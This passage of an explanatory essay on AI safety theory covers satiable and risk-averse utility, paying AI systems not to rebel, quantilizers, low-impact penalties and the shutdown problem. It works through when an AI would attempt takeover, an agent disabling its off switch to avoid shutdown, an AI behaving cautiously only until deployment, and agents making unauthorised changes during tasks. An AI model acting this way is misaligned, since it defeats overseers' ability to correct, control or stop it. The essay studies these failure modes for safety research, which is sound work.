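The linear agent would gamble even with a 99.9% chance of losing everything. The agent whose utility levels off already has 99% of the utility it could ever get, so it gambles only if its chance of failure is below about 1%. The capped agent has nothing to gain. (The logarithmic function adds 1 because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Without the 1, the agent would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing.)

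Now suppose the agent discovers that it could win a million times as much, while its safe share stays the same. The linear agent will now gamble on a chance as low as one in ten billion, and the logarithmic agent on a chance as low as about one in six. The other two agents make the same choices as before. Logarithmic utility grows slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can outweigh any safe share.

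An upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee caution either. If we replace 10⁻⁶ with 0.1 in the third function, utility still can't exceed 1, but the agent gambles whenever its chance of success is above 0.0011, because the share it can keep safely is too small to satisfy it. The agent's caution depends on whether its utility has levelled off by the time it reaches that share.

That share may also be enormous by human standards. If the agent can reach a billion galaxies, a millionth of them is a thousand, which would only half satisfy the third agent. An agent that one warehouse could satisfy would change the world far less.

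### Taking what is cheap and safe

Satiable preferences make an agent less willing to take risks for more resources, but an agent with any remaining use for resources will still take whatever it can get safely and with little effort. The third agent in the table would gain about 0.0099 by going from its safe share to everything, so it would take everything if it could do so without risk or effort.

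In his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet. The agent could still use the rest of the cosmos to build ever stronger defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to arrange it. If collecting resources kept getting easier, the agent might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

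The same preference can therefore lead to opposite behaviour at different levels of ability. For example, the third agent keeps its share if it has an even chance of victory, but tries to take everything if its chance is 99.9%.

Satiation does mean that an agent that already controls everything loses less utility by showing restraint. Giving up a billionth of its resources lowers the linear agent's utility by 10⁻⁹, but lowers the third agent's by only about 10⁻¹⁵. A concern for humans a million times weaker could therefore be enough to persuade the third agent to spare Earth.

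### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom argued that an agent might not be able to satisfy completely even a goal of making a fixed number of things. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips and has made them. It can still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again in case the first check went wrong. Each round of tests brings a smaller benefit than the last. But if testing has no downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same argument about a goal of making exactly a million paperclips.

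Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has succeeded and 0 otherwise, and that it is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Each round of tests, with any repairs, removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first round raises its expected utility by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. Every further round adds something, but all the rounds together can't add more than 0.001.

The agent stops testing after two rounds if each round reduces its utility by only 0.00005. A small risk can also stop it. If seizing the resources for more tests carried a 0.2% chance that someone would destroy the paperclips, the agent's expected loss would be larger than any possible gain.

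More matter also doesn't reduce every kind of doubt. An agent that is unsure whether its designers would count a bent piece of wire as a paperclip can't find out by building telescopes. Bostrom's argument is correct if further resources keep reducing the agent's doubt and acquiring them takes very little effort and risk. These conditions are demanding. A superintelligent agent without rivals might meet them, but a weaker agent probably wouldn't.

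### Accepting "good enough"

One remedy is to have the agent accept any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, which economists call satisficing. If the threshold is 0.95, an agent that is 99.9% sure it has 32 paperclips has no reason to do more.

However, satisficing doesn't rule out larger plans. Turning the planet into a paperclip factory with a billion inspectors would also reach the 0.95 threshold. Which acceptable plan the agent picks depends on how it searches. If it tries simple plans first, it may just buy some wire and bend it. But building a maximiser and telling it to make 32 paperclips is also simple to describe, and it would meet the threshold too.

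The threshold also has to be low enough for a modest plan to meet. If bending wire gives the agent 99.9% confidence but its designers require 99.99999%, only more elaborate plans are acceptable.

Designers could require the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. This would rule out the factory. But the agent would then minimise resource use as single-mindedly as the other agent maximised paperclips, and it might steal the wire if theft used less of the resources its designers had told it to count.

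### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different remedy in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. She was concerned with utility functions that leave out something people care about. For example, an expected utility maximiser assigned to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its utility function doesn't penalise crashes.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of choosing, such as asking a competent person. Its designers pick a number q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps plans from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to its base probability.

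With q = 0.01, for example, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of what people would do. Each plan in that group becomes 100 times as likely as it was, and every other plan becomes impossible. In general, no plan's probability rises by a factor of more than 1/q. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost (quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) × expected cost (base distribution)

This bound holds even for harms the designers didn't think of, such as a stock market crash.

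Suppose people's plans for a workshop produce anywhere from 0 to 100 paperclips, spread evenly, so the average is 50. Another plan, which a person would pick with a probability of one in a billion, dismantles the planet and produces trillions. A maximiser picks this plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it with a probability of one in ten million, and otherwise makes about 99.5 paperclips on average. The quantilizer can have the same utility function as the maximiser, so even an agent with open-ended preferences need not reshape the world if it chooses plans this way.

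The bound is only useful if the base distribution is safe enough. If one in 200 human plans would be disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan half the time. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and a person would take each one time in a thousand and both one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with the same q, could take both one time in a hundred. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this problem.

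A more serious difficulty is that people would want a superintelligent agent to do things that people can't. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to be likely to find such a plan. The bound then allows harm to rise a millionfold. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximiser.

How to train such a system is also an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

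### When an AI would rather cooperate

In the gamble, the agent had a safe share to keep. In practice, whether it has one would often depend on what humans let it have. Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) considers AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, overpower humanity. Shulman argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in this case than for very powerful systems, because such an AI is less likely to win and so has less reason to fight.

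On his analysis, the AI compares the expected utility of cooperating with that of successful and failed aggression. Call these C, S and F. If S is greater than F, the AI fights when

p > (C − F)/(S − F)

The earlier gamble is the case where F is zero. Suppose humans offer an AI a share of 10⁻⁴. If its utility is linear, it fights when its chance of winning is above 10⁻⁴, and humans would have to offer half of everything to raise that threshold to 0.5. If its utility levels off as in the third row of the table, the same offer raises the threshold to 0.99.

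Shulman suggested that if people can't build robustly safe AI, they might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what such a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning a conflict with humans.

If cooperation is worth no more to the AI than failure, the threshold is zero, and even a satiable agent would fight at any odds because it has nothing to lose. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe conditions that could create this situation. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals. The philosophers argue that a desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead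 to catastrophe under such conditions.

Humans could also try to make failure worse for the AI, which lowers F. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence requires the two sides to have somewhat comparable power. Once an AI is nearly certain to win, F hardly affects its decision.

An AI might want power too weakly to seek human extinction. A risk-averse agent also prefers a guaranteed share of the available resources to a proportional chance of getting them all. For example, it would choose half of them for certain over a 50% chance of everything. If several AI systems had preferences that limited resources could satisfy, they would have a reason to bargain with one another instead of fighting over everything.

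### Paying AI systems not to rebel

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them for their work. If a system turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, it would prefer a likely payment to a less likely takeover. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

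where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how risk-averse it is.

Suppose α is 0.01. The AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of receiving whatever humans promise it for cooperating. Failure in either case leaves it with nothing. A successful takeover is worth almost exactly 1, so it cooperates if the promised payment x satisfies

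0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

About $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this equals a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility and the same beliefs would want about 98% of the universe.

Developers wouldn't have to get α exactly right. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for the labour of a very capable system. But if α were too large, the AI would be so risk-averse that it might try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

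Thornley and MacAskill chose this function partly because it has an upper limit, which the logarithmic function in the earlier table lacks. With this function, the AI's choices between gambles also don't depend on how much it already owns, so it wouldn't take bigger risks as its savings grew.

The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of receiving its payment. If it thinks a takeover has a 99.9% chance of succeeding and humans have a 99% chance of keeping their promise, no payment is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limitation for extremely powerful systems. They hope to reach agreements with weaker ones first, paying them to reveal any unintended goals and to help align their successors. The proposal could reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent agent with satiable preferences would leave the world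 alone.

### Would risk aversion cause other problems?

One objection to making AIs risk-averse is that useful work often involves risk. An AI running a company couldn't refuse every investment that might lose money. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI only has to be cautious about its own wealth. Most hedge fund traders are also risk-averse about their own wealth, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's money.

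More troublingly, caution itself might give an agent a reason to change the world. The recommended function is nearly flat for large gains but falls steeply for losses. With α at 0.01, no gain is worth more than 1, while an outcome of −2,000 is worth about −485 million. Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and applies this function to the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. It would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

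Risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI with the wrong final goal. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

An AI might also take over to protect itself against such catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and a successful takeover would prevent this. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it reduces the probability of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but gives the AI a 51% chance of being paid enough to make $394 worth of blue paperclips. This leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without any blue paperclips to offset it. The function gives so much weight to this worst outcome that the AI prefers to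 cooperate, though only by a small margin, and only if it expects that it could still collect and spend the money during a catastrophe.

Omohundro's argument about circular trades gives an AI no reason to change preferences like these. An agent with this utility function still maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with such trades. A sophisticated AI might still come to reject these preferences, because, as Thornley and MacAskill admit, it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

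Diminishing returns alone wouldn't stop an AI from finishing its task and then using up the world's resources to make sure it had succeeded, though a commenter on Forethought's newsletter thought they would. The agent that wants 32 paperclips already gets a smaller benefit from each round of tests, but it stops only if testing has some drawback or risk.

### Would the caution survive larger stakes?

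Developers can train an AI on bets worth a few dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned from small bets carries over to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high stakes. Thornley, who also worked on the study, and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. This supports the idea that a model can learn a general attitude to risk. It is weaker evidence about an AI that believes it has a real opportunity, because nobody could have given the model the prizes in the high-stakes gambles.

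Thornley and MacAskill note that the training could also fail if an AI already wants a vast amount of resources and understands that it is in training, because it might then choose cautiously only until it is deployed. They think risk aversion may be easier to instil early than a goal such as following instructions, because risk aversion is a simple pattern and developers can easily calculate which bet a cautious agent should choose. But they acknowledge that they can only speculate about how quickly an AI would learn each.

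Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), which is about preferences that an AI has acquired unintentionally. His main example is an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but does careless safety research because it wants high scores. Satisfying that desire might let it concentrate on the research.

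High scores would take far fewer resources to provide than money or computers. Thornley and MacAskill still prefer to offer real resources, because an AI that cares about its score may care about other things too. If it also wants as many paperclips as possible, a perfect score doesn't satisfy that preference, and the AI may still have a reason to rebel.

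## Preferences for leaving the world as it is

Some agents might have no reason to reshape the world because they dislike change. Whether such an agent would leave the world alone depends on what it compares the world with. It might prefer that the world stay in its present state, that the world develop as it would have without the agent, or that the agent itself not cause large changes.

### Three agents and three events

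Suppose that three superintelligent agents each have one of these preferences and no others.

| Event | Keep the world as it is now | Keep the world as it would have been without the agent | Cause no large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid approaches Earth | Deflects it | Lets it hit | Lets it hit |
| People build a city | Stops them | Lets them, unless they are building it because of the agent | Lets them |
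| People build a rival AI | Stops them or destroys the rival | Lets them, unless they are building it because of the agent | Lets them |

The agent that wants the world to stay as it is now would intervene most, because the world keeps changing without its help. Besides stopping the city, it might have to prevent births, deaths and inventions. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, so keeping Earth's climate the same for that long would mean shading the planet or moving it. The agent would also have a reason to control people in advance, since they could always change something later. A preference for no change can therefore lead to large changes to the world, though their scale depends on what the agent wants to preserve. An agent that only wanted one painting to keep its colours would have far less to control.

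The agent in the next column allows whatever would have happened anyway, but it has a reason to prevent events that its own existence causes. For example, people might build the city because the agent invented a cheaper kind of concrete, or build the rival because they fear the agent. Arbital's *Low impact* gives similar examples of an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It might cause other deaths to keep Earth's death statistics constant, or edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. A famous superintelligent agent would already have affected markets, governments and research, so restoring the history that would have happened without it could be an enormous project.

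The agent that wants to cause no large changes compares acting with doing nothing from now on. Doing nothing always satisfies its preference, so it gains nothing by acting, like any agent that ranks the default outcome first. But it wouldn't protect the world from anyone or anything else. It would let the asteroid hit because deflecting it would be a very large change. If small changes didn't count, it could also be willing to take a planet apart in many small steps, so its designers would have to make it count their combined effect.

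### Low-impact AI

An agent that only wants to avoid affecting the world is of little use, so researchers have tried to combine this preference with a task. They favour the status quo because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) puts it, a random change is "more likely to be very bad than very good". Another reason is that designers can't list everything an agent shouldn't break.

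Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ determines how much impact matters. R compares the world in which the AI is on with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To make the second world possible, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people couldn't tell whether it was on and its mere existence would change very little.

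Any action moves some atoms, so R has to ignore most differences. One suggestion is to describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be a list of values for all these variables, and let X be the event that the AI is switched on. Then

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

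where the maximum runs over all possible lists. The hope is that no agent could gain great power without making some of these lists much more or less likely.

The formula uses probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could predict. For example, an AI might make breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a close election because of what he ate. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want making the breakfast to count as high impact, and it doesn't if the AI couldn't have foreseen its effect on the election.

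A superintelligent agent might foresee it, though. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that the better an agent can predict the detailed consequences of its actions, the more likely such a penalty is to stop it from acting at all. Arbital describes the opposite danger, which is that if any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the AI might as well have the atoms end up where it wants them.

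Armstrong and Levinstein also require u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise a large enough success at the task could outweigh the penalty. Low impact therefore works best when the agent's task is satiable.

Sometimes people would want a large impact. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose splitting the job between two AIs. One calculates the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little impact. Since both AIs are in fact on, the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each would have to act on an assumption it can see is false.

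### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated an impact penalty into two parts: a baseline, which is the state that the agent's results are compared with, and a measure of how far the results differ from it. Their three baselines correspond closely to the three preferences:

- The starting state is how the world was when the agent began.
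- The inaction baseline is how the world would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is how the world would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Their measure, relative reachability, is based on how easily the agent can get to every possible state. Let reach(x, s) be 1 if the agent is already in state s when it starts from x, smaller if s is further away, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

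average over all s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current state, s), 0)

Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach, so the penalty is larger. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

In one simulated environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it, although this didn't help the agent reach its goal. This is a smaller-scale version of stopping people from building a city. The agent didn't interfere with the sushi under either of the other two baselines.

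The inaction baseline fails in another environment, where a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent rescues the vase on the first step and loses 2 points for every step at which the world differs from the baseline. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps losing points for as long as the vase is safe. It can end the penalty after, say, three steps by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

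With the stepwise baseline, suppose the agent instead loses 2 points once for each action that changes what will happen to the vase.

| Baseline | Keeps the vase safe | Puts it back to break |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 50 − 20 × 2 = 10 | 50 − 3 × 2 = 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does best by saving the vase, collecting its reward and then letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Several of their penalties led to offsetting with the inaction baseline, but none did with the stepwise baseline.

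### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a task reward R and several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences over all n auxiliary functions:

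penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 points on each if it did nothing now. Breaking a vase would reduce one of them to 6, for a penalty of 4. Seizing a factory would raise both to 15, for a penalty of 10. These penalties are divided by the scale, which is 20, so with λ = 1 the agent loses 0.2 for breaking the vase and 0.5 for seizing the factory.

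AUP therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from destroying things. Turner proposed the idea in an online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and wrote that it might largely neutralise three of Omohundro's drives: self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources. He hoped a safe measure would make even unaligned agents do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things".

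The method relies on the fact that an action that destroys something useful usually interferes with many goals, so checking its effect on a few random goals may reveal damage to things people care about. In small simulated worlds, five random auxiliary functions were enough. But the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, so an action that hurts people without affecting what the agent can do later incurs little or no penalty.

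### Tests of the idea

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent got rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in certain places, but not for leaving patterns of green cells undisturbed. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those patterns.

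For each task, they generated sets of eight environments, usually four sets, and averaged the results over five training runs per set. They compared AUP, using a single auxiliary function, with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. The results were weaker in the other tasks. In one, AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and in another it caused 63% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent while earning less reward.

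They also tried penalising any difference from the starting state. This penalty spared more green cells than AUP did in two tasks where little changed on its own. In the task where new cells appeared, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the agents in the same environments they were trained in, and a game with no people in it can't show how a superintelligent agent would treat people.

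More recent work still uses some of these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) relates Krakovna's penalty to newer methods for language-model agents, including one that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

Current agents still cause unwanted side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models attempted 201 office tasks and made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions explain only part of this, because the models also made such changes in 8.4% of runs on tasks with a trap but no ambiguity. We can't infer from these figures whether the models have any preference about change, since a careless agent that wanted to leave everything else alone could make the same mistakes.

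### What remains unsolved

**The baseline.** Doing nothing can be dangerous. If an AI driving a car stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline always contains a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road might be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

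The stepwise baseline also removes useful kinds of offsetting. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty counts predicted effects, the agent loses points for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterward. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a new baseline that lets the agent close the door but not put the rescued vase back on the belt.

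No baseline can determine which changes are bad. If an AI running a chemical plant is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste, it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Designers can give some changes more weight, but then they have to specify what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Krakovna acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this might be no easier than teaching the AI human values in general. She thought a separate term for impact could still make the agent's objective easier to understand.

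The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline includes a broken vase too.

Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an off switch. An agent has two steps to disable the switch before it shuts down. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives it one point for every step it stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

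To correct this, designers can simulate what would happen later if the agent took its action and then did nothing. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this exaggerates the harm done by actions that need a follow-up. An agent that jumps, for example, would seem certain to land badly, because in the simulation it does nothing to prepare for the landing.

If the impact penalty has too little weight, the agent ignores its impact, and if it has too much, the agent does nothing. In SafeLife, the AUP agent stopped moving when the weight, λ, was high. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but warned that the first thing it does might already be dangerous.

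Suppose a modest plan achieves 0.9 on the task, a drastic plan achieves 1, and doing nothing achieves 0. If the plans' impacts are 1 and 100, the agent chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.001 and 0.9, so the designers have plenty of room for error. But even a modest success might attract attention and influence how people use AI. If the measure includes these effects, the impacts might be 10 and 11, and the agent would never choose the modest plan. It would do nothing when μ is above about 0.091 and choose the drastic plan when μ is below that.

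Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight while the system is in use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. This can limit how often an agent makes recoverable mistakes, but it can't prevent an irreversible first mistake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives reversibility strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success can outweigh it. Taken literally, even the slightest improvement in reversibility then outweighs any success, and the agent pursues its task only when its options are equally reversible.

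## Preferences about the agent's own conduct and shutdown

A conduct preference is a preference about what the agent itself does, apart from the results. For example, an agent might refuse to lie even when one lie would prevent ten lies by others. Most of the theorems about resources and power omit such preferences, although an agent that has them can still maximise expected utility.

### Any behaviour can maximise some utility function

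In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that an agent can maximise expected utility while following any rule for choosing actions, even one that makes a robot twitch forever. His construction gives the robot one unit of utility for every step at which it does what the rule prescribes. The robot can't do better than follow the rule, so twitching forever maximises its expected utility.

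Giving the robot one unit of utility per twitch works only if it can't affect how long it runs. Suppose a person will switch it off after three steps, unless it spends the first step jamming the switch, in which case it runs for ten. Twitching from the start earns 3 units and jamming the switch earns 9, so the robot jams the switch. We can correct this by giving a utility of 1 to histories in which the robot twitches at every step it runs, and 0 to all others, so that jamming the switch earns nothing. A robot that wants as many twitches as possible has an outcome preference and could use more resources, but one that only wants to keep to its rule has no use for them.

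AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the same trick works for any behaviour, because some utility function ranks the resulting history above all others. So Omohundro's argument that an AI would come to have a utility function doesn't imply that it would change the world, because that also depends on which utility function it has.

One reply is that nobody would build a superintelligent agent to twitch. People want AI systems to cure diseases and design rockets, and these tasks take long series of steps that rarely succeed by chance. A system that reliably finds such steps, and finds new ones when something blocks the first, must choose its actions for their results. Training that rewards results would also tend to remove a preference for twitching. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that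 Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that the demand for consistency still pushes AI systems towards reliably making certain outcomes more likely.

The reply makes it likely that a very capable agent would have some preferences about outcomes, but it doesn't show that the agent would have only those. For example, people who invent rocket engines can also care about how they treat their colleagues.

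### Combining the two kinds of preference

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made this point in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think we can build one that never acts on such preferences. He proposes adding a different kind of preference. In his example, a paperclip maximiser scores every plan on how well it fits each of two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average.

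"Remain" is the important word. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the AI gives them equal weight.

| Plan | Paperclip score | Average if people must stay in control throughout | Average if only control at the end counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factories people allow | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Take control and keep it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take control, then hand it back | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

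An AI that cares only about the final state takes over and returns control when it has finished. One that cares about the whole course of events runs the factories it is allowed to run, but it also takes over if control gets less than about 41% of the total weight.

Byrnes considers whether such an AI would rewrite itself to drop its preference for keeping humans in control, or build a successor without it. It wouldn't do so deliberately, because the plan would score very badly on that preference. More generally, an agent's preferences about outcomes need not lead it to remove other preferences that get in their way, because it would judge the removal by all its present preferences, including the one it would lose. The AI might still drop its preference for human control by accident.

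He admits that an AI with only the paperclip preference would make more paperclips, so a cautious AI could lose out to a less cautious rival. His largest open problem is what happens in unfamiliar situations where the idea of humans being in control breaks down. The AI might give lower scores to plans that lead to such situations, or ask a person, but he doesn't claim this solves the problem.

One commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract to test. The commenter argued that MIRI had tried much harder and in more concrete terms, and that Byrnes should write "the humans remain in control" as a formula for a toy environment. The objection is fair, because the proposal shows that outcome preferences and conduct preferences can coexist but not how to give an AI the right mixture.

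### Could others exploit the agent?

Omohundro uses circular trades to argue that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose resources. Byrnes discusses a version in which a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another until he has the pizza he started with. He wastes his money if he cares only about which pizza he gets, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. We can't tell whether someone is exploiting him until we know what he wants, so the argument can't establish that he wants a particular pizza.

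The argument's second weakness concerns gaps in an agent's preferences. To maximise expected utility, an agent must prefer one option in every pair or value both equally. Suppose an agent prefers an unscratched car to the same car with a scratch, but has no preference between either car and a boat. It can't value the scratched car and the boat equally, because then it would prefer the unscratched car to the boat. A trader could offer it the boat for the unscratched car, and then the scratched car for the boat. If it accepted both trades, it would end up with something worse than it started with.

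Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite don't show that such an agent must accept a loss. It can follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the unscratched car, it keeps the boat. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) also rejects the argument that AI systems would have to act as if they maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation. Tarsney, whose own theorems assume expected utility, says in a footnote that he is sceptical of the argument too.

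Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember its earlier options. An agent that forgets them could still lose money, but a superintelligent agent should be able to remember them. The risk of being exploited gives it a reason to avoid trades it regards as losses, which it can do without filling every gap in its preferences.

### Why an agent would interfere with its off switch

Gaps in an agent's preferences matter because an agent that ranks everything usually has a reason to interfere with its off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains a theorem that Thornley published in 2024 about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows from the interference, not about the interference itself.

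Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. The chance that people press the shutdown button is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it resists and 90% if it encourages them to press it.

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Prevent pressing | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Cause pressing | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

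An agent that assigns a value of 10 to running and 4 to shutting down resists having its shutdown button pressed. If we swap the two values, it tries to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between running and shutting down.

Thorstad objects that this argument leaves out the shutdown request itself. When people ask an agent to shut down, they give it evidence that something is wrong. If the agent then thinks that continuing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, far less than the 4 it gets from shutting down. The agent may also care about respecting the request. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

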